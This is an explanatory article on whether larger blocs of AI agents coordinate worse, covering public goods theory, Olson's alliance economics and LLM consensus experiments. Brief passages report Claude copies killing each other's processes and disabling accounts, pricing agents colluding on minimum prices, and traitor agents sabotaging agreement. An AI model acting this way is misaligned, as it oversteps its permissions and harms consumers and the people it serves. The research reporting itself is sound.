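# Do larger coalitions of AI agents coordinate worse? Group size, free-riding and agreement in opposing blocs

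## What a coalition of AI agents is and how it can fail

A coalition of AI agents is a group of AI systems that act for allied parties and gain together if their side does well. An AI agent here is a system that chooses actions on someone's behalf. In current experiments it is usually a language model with instructions and a few tools. Researchers disagree about whether larger coalitions work less well.

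Suppose two rival alliances of states each put AI agents in charge of a joint air-defence network. One alliance has 4 members and the other has 16, and every member state has one agent, which controls that state's budget, radars and interceptors. The agents in each alliance have to pay for their network, which protects every member whether or not that member paid, and agree on one plan for who covers which stretch of sky. If the agents hold back money, the network is thin. If they pay in full but follow two different plans, the network leaves some areas uncovered and covers others twice.

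An agent's principal is the actor on whose behalf it acts, a term used in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Here each principal is a state, but it can also be a company or a single person. The agents of one alliance form a bloc, and the number of agents that must act together is the group size, n. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) assumes that each agent belongs to exactly one coalition, because limits on computing budgets and on how much text a model can take in keep an agent from serving two at once. The air-defence case fits this assumption, but it would not if a state belonged to both alliances.

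No alliance is known to run its defences this way. NATO is the closest real case, and it links national systems that remain under national rules. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* describes trials in Latvia of AI tools meant to sift sensor data and suggest options, while humans keep authority over decisions to engage. The allies also pledged at their Ankara summit to make their AI models interoperable, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO’s digital arsenal*. The pledge does not specify who sets the common standards.

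### Paying into a common pot

Economists model the payment problem as a public goods game. Each of n players holds one unit and either pays it into a pot or keeps it. The rules multiply the pot by a number k and split the result equally among all n players, including those who paid nothing. If c players contribute, the payoffs are:

- for a player who contributes: k·c/n
- for a player who withholds: k·c/n + 1

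Take the alliance of 4 and let k = 2. If all four agents contribute, the pot of 4 becomes 8 and each gets 2. If none does, each keeps its unit and ends with 1. Full contribution is plainly better for everyone, yet each agent does better still by leaving the paying to its allies:

| Other agents that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
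| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

An agent ends up with 0.5 more by withholding in every row. Each unit put in the pot becomes 2, and the contributor gets back a quarter of that, so it gives up 1 to receive 0.5. The other 1.5 goes to the three allies. The contributor's return on one unit, k/n, is called the marginal return. An agent that withholds is free-riding, which means it benefits from what others contribute without contributing itself.

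This is a dilemma when contributing raises the group's total, which requires k above 1, but loses money for the contributor, which requires k below n. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in public goods games, uses a multiplier between those limits, so the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone) is for everyone to contribute nothing. Both conditions also hold in *SA-IGA* (2018), a paper on learning algorithms, where the pot doubles and each dollar invested returns 50 cents to the investor. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) writes the payoffs differently. Everyone receives a benefit B·l/n when l players contribute, and each contributor bears a cost C. Setting B = k and C = 1 gives the game above with every payoff lower by 1.

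Group size matters here because the marginal return has n in its denominator. But the formula describes a single round in which each player considers only its own payoff. Over many rounds, an agent can base its choice on what the others did before, so withholding may no longer be the best reply.

### The game between the blocs

Hurwitz (1993), in *Team Games as Models of Intergroup Conflicts*, objects to the two usual ways of modelling conflict between blocs. A two-player game treats each bloc as a single actor, so it leaves out the problem of getting members to contribute. An ordinary n-player game includes that problem but not the rivalry between blocs. Bornstein (2002), in *Intergroup conflict*, describes a family of "team games" that include both, and in which the best choices for the individual, for the group and for all the players together can all differ.

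To extend the example above to such a game, suppose two blocs of 4 agents face each other. Each contributor still adds 0.5 to the payoff of every agent in its own bloc, but now also subtracts 0.5 from the payoff of every agent in the other bloc.

A single agent still gains 0.5 by withholding its unit. For the bloc, full contribution beats no contribution by 1 per member, whatever the rival does. But if both blocs contribute in full, their efforts cancel and every agent ends with 0, whereas if nobody on either side contributes, every agent keeps its unit and ends with 1. These three properties define the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, the game Goren and Bornstein used in the laboratory in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*.

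A failure inside one bloc can therefore benefit agents outside it. When one agent withholds its unit, it gains 0.5, its three allies lose 1.5 in total, and the four members of the rival bloc gain 2 in total. The two blocs together are better off by 1, because the contest would have used up the unit. A finding that large blocs mobilise badly would therefore worry a member of a large bloc but might reassure everyone else.

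It also makes data hard to interpret. Low contribution can mean that a bloc failed to mobilise or that the two blocs have made a kind of peace, and Goren and Bornstein designed their experiment to distinguish the two. They put 120 students into pairs of three-person teams for 60 rounds. In half of the sessions, teammates could talk among themselves, but never to the other team. Without talk, players contributed 25% of the time on average, and the rate drifted down as individuals learned that contributing did not benefit them. With talk, the average was 63%, but hardly any session was close to it. In four of the ten sessions with talk, both teams ended up contributing nothing, in three they approached full contribution, and three stayed in between. These sessions show that better cooperation within teams can lead to either peace or escalation, but ten are too few to estimate how often talk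 leads to each.

Those players were people, and few experiments with language models combine repeated play inside groups with competition between them. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) is one that does. Most of the others study a single group, often a tiny one. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* quotes an earlier complaint that games with two or three agents cannot show coalition effects. Claims about a bloc of 16 facing a bloc of 4 are therefore mostly inferred from groups that had no rival.

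### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by how much the agents' objectives overlap and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. Having the same goal means that they win or lose together, so two agents competing for a prize only one can win do not qualify. Agents with the same goal have no reason to cheat, but they can still choose incompatible actions. For example, if four agents each pick one of two equally good air-defence plans at random, without communicating, all four will choose the same plan only one time in eight.

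Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two GPT-3.5 driving models. They trained one to yield to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to yield to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The result shows that agents that are competent alone can fail together. The 77.5% failure rate is not an estimate of how often agents will fail in practice, because the experimenters created the conflict deliberately and the models are old.

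Coalition members may reach different decisions even when they all run the same software. *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case in which two allied units run one model under the same rules. Both units' computers wait for a verification result. One receives it in time, while the other is under heavier load, reaches its time limit and follows a fallback procedure. Nobody has reported such a failure in the field.

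Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which some agent could do better without another doing worse. The definition covers free-riding as well as war. The round in which all four allies withhold and get 1 each is conflict in this sense, since all of them could have had 2.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, without being told about the others. The agents took each other's interference for deliberate obstruction, killed each other's processes and disabled each other's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The conflict arose because the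 agents' instructions were incompatible, so a bloc of identical agents may not have identical goals.

In collusion, by contrast, the harm comes from the agents cooperating. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where the spread of price-setting algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with more than one station. Anthropic found the same tendency in language models. It placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no channel at all, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

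When blocs compete, whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on who is judging it. If the agents in two rival blocs quietly stop contributing, the result is peace in an arms race but a cartel in a price war.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) sorts failures by mechanism, which brings out a kind that classifying by goals tends to hide. The first on its list is "accidental steering", in which several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not foresee. In the paper's simplest model, each agent moves a shared measure slightly. This movement serves the agents' goals up to a threshold and harms them beyond it. The group can cross the threshold even though no single agent can. If the threshold is 1 and each agent pushes by 0.1, 4 agents stay safe at 0.4, while 16 cross the threshold and reach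 1.6 without any free-riding or disagreement. The example assumes that agents push just as hard in larger groups, but they might ease off if they could count their allies.

### What "larger" can mean

The alliance of 16 has more agents and more principals than the alliance of 4 and, if every state brings the same budget, four times the resources. In most real alliances these three grow together, but with AI agents it is easy to change one without the others.

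Software is easy to copy, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so a single state could run 16 agents. Anthropic did something like this when it gave 45 agents the same prompt to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The group was large but had only one principal. With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents found 266 flaws. In this task, one agent's miss does not spoil another agent's work.

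The opposite arrangement is one agent for many principals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares it with a team of agents. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either one agent serves all of them, or each researcher has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value and the teams achieved 30%. The number of users was the same in both arrangements, so it cannot explain the gap. The number of agents might explain it, but so might the fact that the single agent saw every request in one place, and the comparison cannot separate the two because it changes both at once.

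Resources are the easiest of the three to overlook. If every agent has one unit, 16 agents that each contribute 30% put in 4.8 units, while 4 agents that contribute everything put in 4. A larger bloc can therefore coordinate worse per member and still contribute more than its rival. To test the effect of headcount alone, an experimenter would have to give each of the 16 agents a quarter of a unit, so that both blocs have the same total.

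### The main positions

One view holds that larger blocs contribute less. With a fixed multiplier, a contributor gets back a smaller share of its own contribution as the bloc grows, and a single missing contribution becomes harder to notice. On this view, an agent that serves its principal faithfully will withhold its contribution, and more readily in a bloc of 16 than in a bloc of 4.

A separate worry is that larger groups may find it harder to agree, even if every agent contributes its full share. More agents can end up on different plans in more ways, and a group of language models may split into camps or keep talking past its deadline. On this view, there may be a size beyond which a group of agents running a given model almost never reaches full agreement without help.

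Others think that size does no harm or even helps. A larger bloc brings more resources to a contest, and what its members produce together may be worth more when more of them share it. If the multiplier on contributions to the shared pot rises with membership, each member's marginal return from contributing need not fall.

Others think that how well a coalition holds together depends on who owns the agents, whether a rival is putting pressure on them, and whether the coalition has rules that reward contributing and penalize leaving, rather than on the number of agents. They would expect 16 agents with one owner to hold together better than 4 agents with four owners and no such rules.

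## The case that larger blocs contribute less

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational people with a shared interest will not act together to pursue it unless their group is quite small, or something compels them to contribute or rewards them separately for contributing. Each member bears the whole burden of their own contribution, while the benefit goes to everyone. Olson held that this applies even when every member wants the goal and agrees with the others on how to reach it. He was challenging an assumption then common in the social sciences, that people with a shared interest will band together and pursue it.

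### The member who pays alone

In Olson's model, whether anyone pays for a collective good depends on how much of the group's gain goes to a single member. Let V be the whole group's gain from the good, C its cost, and F the fraction of V that one member receives. That member gains by buying the good alone if F·V > C.

Suppose a radar chain costs 10 and is worth 60 to an alliance as a whole. If 4 states share the gain equally, each receives 15, and any of them would profit from paying for the whole chain. If 16 states share it equally, each receives 3.75, and none would. But if one of the 16 is large enough to receive a quarter of the gain, it still gets 15, so it buys the chain and the others benefit without paying. The number of members therefore matters less when their shares are very unequal. The example assumes that the total gain stays at 60 however many states join, an assumption that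 critics of Olson reject for goods such as deterrence.

Even a group with such a member gets too little, because a member who buys alone stops when one more unit would cost it more than it gains. A state that receives a quarter of an alliance's gain stops when the last unit still brings the alliance 4 times its cost, and a state that receives a sixteenth stops at 16 times. Olson therefore concludes that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests."

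He noted that groups supplying this kind of good usually welcome newcomers, because more members can share the cost, and he did not conclude that alliances should turn members away. An alliance can gain by growing and still fall further short of what would be best for it.

Olson conceded that a group of altruists might act in the common interest, but he thought this had little practical importance. Altruism could matter more for AI agents, because a state can tell its agent to put the alliance first. But Olson's argument then applies to the state, which would bear all the losses from that instruction and receive only part of the benefit.

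### Large and small allies

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied the argument to NATO. It imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs, but Big Atlantis values defence more. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 10 units on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 4. If they kept buying these amounts as allies, both would have 14 units, and neither would think the last unit worth its cost. Big Atlantis would therefore cut back until the total was 10. Little Atlantis would still have more than the 4 units it would buy for itself, so it would buy none, and Big Atlantis would pay for all 10.

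Real alliances should be less lopsided, because free defence leaves the small country better off and it spends some of what it saves on more defence, but some imbalance should remain. Zeckhauser (2015), looking back on the article, explained that if threat and income per head are equal, a member twice as big gets twice the benefit from each added unit of defence, and so has the stronger incentive to pay for it.

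Defence spending in 1964 fitted the prediction. Across 14 NATO members, Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a country's economy and the share of it spent on defence. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal fits worst, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the model predicts that a state will spend more when its forces also serve purposes of its own. Without Portugal, the correlation would be about 0.73.

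Later tests found that the link between size and defence share weakened from the late 1960s, when NATO came to rely more on conventional forces, which protect the country that owns them more than they protect its allies. European governments also disputed the measure, pointing out that much American military spending served purposes outside Europe and that some of them carried more than their share of United Nations peacekeeping.

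Olson and Zeckhauser made one exception. In an all-out war, a country may want defence so badly that it does not cut back when its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised.

All this evidence concerns who pays within one alliance and does not compare large alliances with small ones. It therefore supports the claim about size only indirectly, by confirming the incentive from which Olson derived it. It also suggests considering a bloc's largest member before counting its members, because a bloc of 16 with one dominant state may be better defended than a bloc of 16 equals.

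### Repeated play and the cost of errors

In the public goods game with k = 2, the marginal return falls from 0.5 in a group of 4 to 0.03 in a group of 64. But allies play repeatedly, and an agent that withholds in one round may lose its allies' contributions in later rounds.

Suppose that every agent follows a rule called grim trigger: contribute as long as everyone has contributed so far, and withhold for ever once anyone has not. An agent that keeps to the rule gets k in every round. An agent that breaks it gets k(n−1)/n + 1 once and then 1 in every later round. Which is better depends on the discount factor δ, the weight that an agent gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. (δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.) Contributing is the better choice if

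k/(1−δ) ≥ k(n−1)/n + 1 + δ/(1−δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (n−k)/(k(n−1)).

With k = 2, the agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.33 in a group of 4 and 0.49 in a group of 64. This minimum rises with n but never exceeds 0.5. An agent that gives the next round half the weight of the present one would therefore have reason to contribute in a group of any size, so impatience cannot explain why large groups collapse.

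Accidental errors can make cooperation break down sooner in larger groups. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per round of failing to contribute by accident, perhaps because a message arrives late. The probability of a round without errors is 0.99ⁿ for n agents, which is 0.96 for 4 agents and 0.53 for 64. Under grim trigger, a single error ends cooperation permanently. The first error occurs on average around round 25 in the group of 4 and around round 2 in the group of 64.

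Agents that foresee this have less reason to contribute in the first place. The future benefits of cooperation now arrive only if nobody slips, so the agent has to multiply δ by 0.99ⁿ before comparing it with the threshold:

| Agents | Marginal return | Discount factor needed without errors | Chance of a round without errors | Discount factor needed with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
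| 16 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.08 | none is high enough |

From 71 agents upwards, no amount of patience makes contributing worthwhile under this rule.

The result depends on how harsh the rule is. Agents that forgive an occasional lapse, or that fine only the agent at fault, would not lose everything because of one late message. The result also depends on agents making errors independently. If all 64 run the same software and tend to fail in the same rounds, error-free rounds will be more common than the table shows.

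### Doubts about the other members

An agent may also hold back because it is unsure whether its allies will cooperate, a problem economists call strategic uncertainty. If it thinks each ally will cooperate with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all its partners cooperate falls from 0.9 in a group of two to 0.43 in a group of nine.

Its effect is normally hard to separate from that of incentives, because both change as a group grows. In a linear public goods game, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises with n, as shown above. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, kept the incentives the same across group sizes. They had 142 people at the University of Düsseldorf play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A player's payoff depended on the proportion of the others who cooperated. In the basic version,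 everyone got 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, a lone defector got 18 and a lone cooperator got 6. These payoffs were the same for every group size, so the discount factor needed for cooperation was always 0.5.

Players could change their choice at any moment and could see what proportion of the group was cooperating, but not who. Each game lasted a random time, 60 seconds on average, and everyone played 21 games in changing groups. In the sessions where players could only cooperate or defect, average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three. Groups of four or more did not improve, and they rarely or never had everyone cooperating at once.

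Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline in cooperation to strategic uncertainty. They inferred this from the design, which rules out the required discount factor as an explanation, and did not measure what players expected of each other. Their theory predicts the direction of the change better than the level of cooperation. Under the theory, cooperation was still the safer choice in a group of nine because the games were so likely to continue from one moment to the next, yet most players defected.

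The size effect was no longer statistically significant when a lone defector got 22 instead of 18. In other sessions, players could set any level of cooperation with a slider. Cooperation in those sessions was low even in small groups, so it had less room to fall as groups grew.

These players were people who could not talk to each other and had no rival group. AI agents might be surer of their allies if they could read each other's instructions, or less sure if different companies built them.

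### Hundreds of language-model strategies

The largest test with language models is by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Asking a model for a decision every round becomes expensive with hundreds of agents, so they had each model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short program that played the game. The program was fixed, but its choices could depend on what had happened so far.

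The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all from the cheaper end of their makers' ranges and run with little reasoning to save money. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as altruistic or prosocial, and half for a "Selfish" one, using words such as opportunistic or self-interested. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, 9,216 in all. The games lasted 20 rounds, and after each round a player learned only how many of the others had cooperated:

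- In the public goods game, k was 2 at every group size.
- In the collective risk game, everyone received 2 if at least half the group contributed, and those who withheld kept 1 more.
- In the common pool game, players harvested a resource that regrows, such as a forest. If everyone took the larger harvest, the stock was gone after one round.

Willis and colleagues measured success by welfare efficiency, which is 0% for the lowest total payoff a group could get and 100% for the highest. In the public goods game, this equals the share of possible contributions that the agents made.

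The prompts had the intended effect. In a separate test against every possible history of a four-player public goods game, Claude's Collective strategies contributed 68% of the time and its Selfish strategies 8%. GPT's rates were almost the same. Gemini's were closer together, at 39% and 14%.

Each model's strategies then played among themselves in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with every mix of attitudes. In the public goods game, the mix mattered most. Welfare in the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when around 40% of the agents were Collective. The most typical GPT strategies show how this can happen. The Collective one contributes at first but stops if fewer than half the group contributed in the previous round, while the Selfish one starts by withholding. If most agents are Selfish, fewer than half the group contributes in the first round, so the Collective agents stop too and contributions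 never recover. Gemini's groups did reasonably well even when every member was Selfish, because many of its Selfish strategies began by contributing.

Larger groups did worse in the other two games. In the collective risk game, larger groups with a Selfish majority deteriorated faster than smaller ones. The same was true of the Claude and GPT groups in the common pool game. Gemini's groups managed the common pool well at n = 4 whatever their mix, but at n = 64 even an all-Collective group reached an efficiency of only 50%.

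### When users copy each other

The sharpest contrast between small and large groups comes from a simulation in which 512 users could change their agents. Each user had a model and an attitude. In every generation the users' agents played several games in random groups, and each user then compared its payoff with that of one other user, chosen at random. The better the other had done, the more likely the user was to copy its model and attitude. The pressure was mild: a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and a far more successful one at most 73% of the time. Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game, with groups of 4 and of 64. These are averages over the last 100 generations:

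| Game | Welfare efficiency, n = 4 | Welfare efficiency, n = 64 | Collective users, n = 4 | Collective users, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the collective risk game, 64 agents would score about 24% if they all withheld, so their 23% does not reflect remaining cooperation. The worst outcome is to miss the target by one contributor, because nearly half the group then contributes for nothing, and withholding by everyone avoids that waste. Four agents would score about 14% if they all withheld, so their 57% reflects real success.

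Willis and colleagues attribute the advantage of small groups to chance differences in their makeup. When agents form random groups of 4, some groups consist entirely of Collective agents. These do so well that other users copy them, even though a Collective agent in a mixed group usually earns less than the Selfish agents beside it. Random groups of 64 nearly all have about the same mix as the whole population, so all-Collective groups hardly ever form.

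In a simplified case, Collective agents contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone contributed in the round before, while Selfish agents never contribute. With k = 2 and 20 rounds, each member of an all-Collective group earns 40. In any mixed group, contributions stop after the first round, and a Collective agent earns slightly less than the Selfish ones. If x is the Collective share of the population, a Collective agent in a group of 4 has only Collective partners with probability x³, and on average it earns more than a Selfish agent when x is above about 30%. In a group of 64 the probability is x⁶³, and x has to be above about 95%. Imitation can therefore sustain cooperation in small groups even if a modest share of the population is Collective at the start, but in large groups nearly everyone would have to be.

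Larger groups still did worse when Willis and colleagues made the influence of payoffs on copying four times weaker or four times stronger. Across these settings, welfare in the public goods game ranged from 49% to 71% with groups of 4 and from 1% to 19% with groups of 64. Results changed little when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of 4.

It is less clear how far this applies to a bloc. The simulation constantly formed new groups, and users could copy anyone in the population, whereas an alliance keeps the same members. If states compared results only within their alliance, they would see that the state that withholds does best, and copying it could wear down cooperation even in an alliance of 4. The small-group advantage needs many groups, so that members of failing ones can see others succeed. The simulation also did not test sizes between 4 and 64, such as a bloc of 16,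 and none of its groups faced a rival.

The agents also lacked most of what allies normally have. They were anonymous, could not communicate and could only cooperate or defect, and the prompts told the models to expect opponents from other AI systems, with no shared norms. Willis and colleagues chose these restrictions to keep the analysis manageable, and they suggest reputation and communication as ways to support cooperation in large groups. Because k stayed at 2, the marginal return also shrank as the group grew, so the public goods result doesn't show which of the two changes lowered contributions. Some economists think the smaller return explains the entire effect.

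Large groups could succeed even under these conditions if their members had the right instructions. In the common pool game, groups using only Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies achieved high welfare at every size, including 256.

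## The case that larger blocs fail to agree even when they want the same thing

Even if all 16 agents in the larger air-defence alliance put the alliance first and contribute their full share, they still have to agree on one plan.

An alliance of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs that may need to coordinate. There are 6 pairs among 4 agents, 120 among 16 and 2,016 among 64, so growing from 4 members to 16 multiplies the pairs by twenty. A shared message board replaces most private conversations, since each agent can post its plan once. But every agent then has n−1 posts to read, and someone still has to reconcile any plans that conflict.

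In a larger group, several plans can also win support at once. If one agent out of four prefers a different plan, it can see that it is alone. Among 16 agents, five may prefer one plan, five another and six a third, and each camp is big enough to look as if it might win. All the experiments that test how much this matters have used single groups with no rival bloc.

### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, reduced agreement to its simplest form, a choice between two options when neither is better. Each run went as follows:

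1. Half of the agents start with one option and half with the other. The options are meaningless letters, k and z, because models favour some words over others, such as "yes" over "no".
2. A program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, with the option each of them supports.
3. The agent replies with the option it wants to support. It has no memory of earlier turns, and nothing in its instructions asks it to agree with anyone.
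4. The program repeats this until all the agents agree or each has had ten turns on average.

An agent's choice depends on how lopsided the list is. Let m be the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the group, so that m is 0 for an even split, 1 if everyone supports the first option and −1 if everyone supports the second. The chance that the agent picks the first option is then close to

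P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force, which measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent is tossing a coin. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2, and the agent picks that option 60% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 4. Physicists use the same formula for the way atoms align in a magnet. It fitted every model that De Marzo and colleagues tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

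The first threshold is β = 1. At that value, an agent that sees a 60–40 split chooses the larger side about 60% of the time, so the split stays about the same. A majority that arises by chance shrinks if β is lower and grows if β is higher, though it may stop short of unanimity. At β = 1.5, it levels off at about 93% of the agents, which leaves three or four on the other side in a group of 50.

Full agreement takes a stronger majority force, and the force needed grows with the size of the group. Suppose all n agents support the same option. On its turn, each agent still has a probability of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other option. If every agent has one turn, about n·e^(−2β) of them will do so, which is fewer than one only if β is above (ln n)/2. This threshold is 1.39 for 16 agents, 1.96 for 50 and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold more carefully.

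This threshold rises slowly, and a model with a constant β of 3 could keep about 400 agents in agreement. The bigger problem is that, for most models, β itself fell as the group grew. The models did simple counting tasks about as well on long lists as on short ones, so De Marzo and colleagues connect the fall to the social setting and the prompt and not to trouble reading the list. The critical group size is the point where the falling β meets the rising threshold:

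| Model | Critical group size | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not reached at 1,000 | – |

The time a group needs to agree rises only slightly as it grows towards its critical size. Beyond that size, the time grows exponentially, and in practice the group never agrees. De Marzo and colleagues illustrated this with 150 agents running Llama 3 70B. Whenever a group failed to agree, they split it into its two camps and gave each camp a new choice. The camps kept splitting until they were small, and one with 25 agents agreed quickly.

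An alliance of 16 is below all four critical sizes, so on this evidence it should have no trouble agreeing on a simple choice if it uses one of these models. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is less certain than the others because De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run with 1,000 agents. Groups of 50 agents running weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not agree in any of their 20 runs.

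### Newer models and real preferences

All these models date from 2023 and 2024. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, but AlphaGalileo's summary of the published version, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, gives the same range of about 30 to 1,000 agents.

The closest thing to a test on newer models is by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They tested nine models, including Gemma 3 27B and versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, mostly in groups of 50, and replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of real opinions. The same curve fitted almost all of the results once they added a term h for the model's own preference:

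P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

They did not estimate new critical sizes, so those of current models could be well above the old ones.

Their results do show that a group can agree on something its members would not otherwise choose. When the researchers asked Gemma agents to choose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group always came to favour renewables, even if nearly all of its members had started out favouring fossil fuels. But for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, β was large enough and h small enough for a Gemma group to stay with an option it would have rejected if its members had started evenly split. In an alliance, a poor plan that gained an early lead could likewise survive even though no agent prefers it.

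Agents might also coordinate more easily on real decisions than on the letters in the experiment. De Marzo told Dolan (2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*) that he expected goals or rewards to make coordination easier. He also warned that following a majority is only one part of coordination and involves no division of labour. The air-defence agents have to agree on one plan and then divide the work.

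### Failing to finish

Agreement is harder when the agents start with many options. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number to all the others with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result counted as a valid consensus only if all the agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

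Without any traitors, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failures were stalls, in which the agents ran out of rounds, and groups rarely stopped on an invalid result. For an alliance under attack, a stall could be as bad as a wrong plan, since nobody would know which sector to cover.

The number of options in this task grows with the group. Sixteen agents can begin with 16 different numbers, so there may be no majority to follow, whereas the agents in the experiment with letters always had two options. Every agent sees every proposal, so a group with a shared rule, such as adopting the lowest number, could agree in the first round. The groups failed to find such a rule for themselves.

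Group size also mattered less than the choice of model. Berdoz and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The larger reached valid consensus in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller in 15.8%. Because two models of the same family differed so much, it is risky to apply these percentages to the much larger models that a state would probably use.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Valid consensus among Qwen3-14B agents fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the prompt warned that the group might contain traitors, although there were none with either prompt. Convergence also took about twice as long. States in a bloc with a rival would have good reason to warn their agents about infiltrators, and the warning alone could slow agreement within the bloc.

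Real traitors did more damage. When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four of them to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, even one made valid consensus collapse. Again, the honest agents mostly failed to agree at all, and seldom agreed on a bad number. These traitors were fairly limited, since they had to send the same message to everyone and could not block or forge messages.

### When agents see different things

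In both of those tasks, no option was better than another. The agents in an alliance would often disagree about facts, because each sees only its own state's radar picture. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied a simple version of this problem in *Flag Game*. A program picks one of 28 national flags and shows each agent a sixteenth of its area. The agents then talk in random pairs. One tells the other which country it thinks the flag belongs to and gives a one-sentence reason, and the listener keeps up to eight such messages in memory.

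Pavlova and Tanaka ran the game with between 4 and 128 GPT-4o agents, about 40 times at each size. The average share of agents with the right answer rose until the group had 16 members and then declined. The outcomes of the runs show what changed:

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into rival camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
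| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Each entry is a range because the result depends on how large a majority counts as agreement and how large a minority counts as a camp. In the remaining runs, the answers were scattered. With about 40 runs per size, the fall in correct agreement from roughly 50% to 40% could be chance, but the increase in splits from 4 agents to 128 is too large to be chance.

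Some pieces of a flag are misleading. Yemen's flag has red, white and black stripes, so an agent that sees only red and white may mistake it for Austria's, which is red and white, while an agent that sees black can rule Austria out. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model of the game, both kinds of agent mostly keep their first belief whatever the others tell them, while agents with ambiguous pieces copy what they hear.

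A small group may have no firm believers on one side or the other. In Pavlova and Tanaka's illustrative example, each agent has a 29% chance of receiving decisive evidence for the truth and a 16% chance of receiving misleading evidence. Among 4 agents, there is a 25% chance that nobody has decisive evidence for the truth and a 50% chance that nobody has misleading evidence. These chances fall to 0.4% and 6% among 16 agents, and both are close to zero among 64. The largest groups therefore nearly always contain firm believers on both sides, who cannot convert each other and whose repeated messages keep the undecided agents divided.

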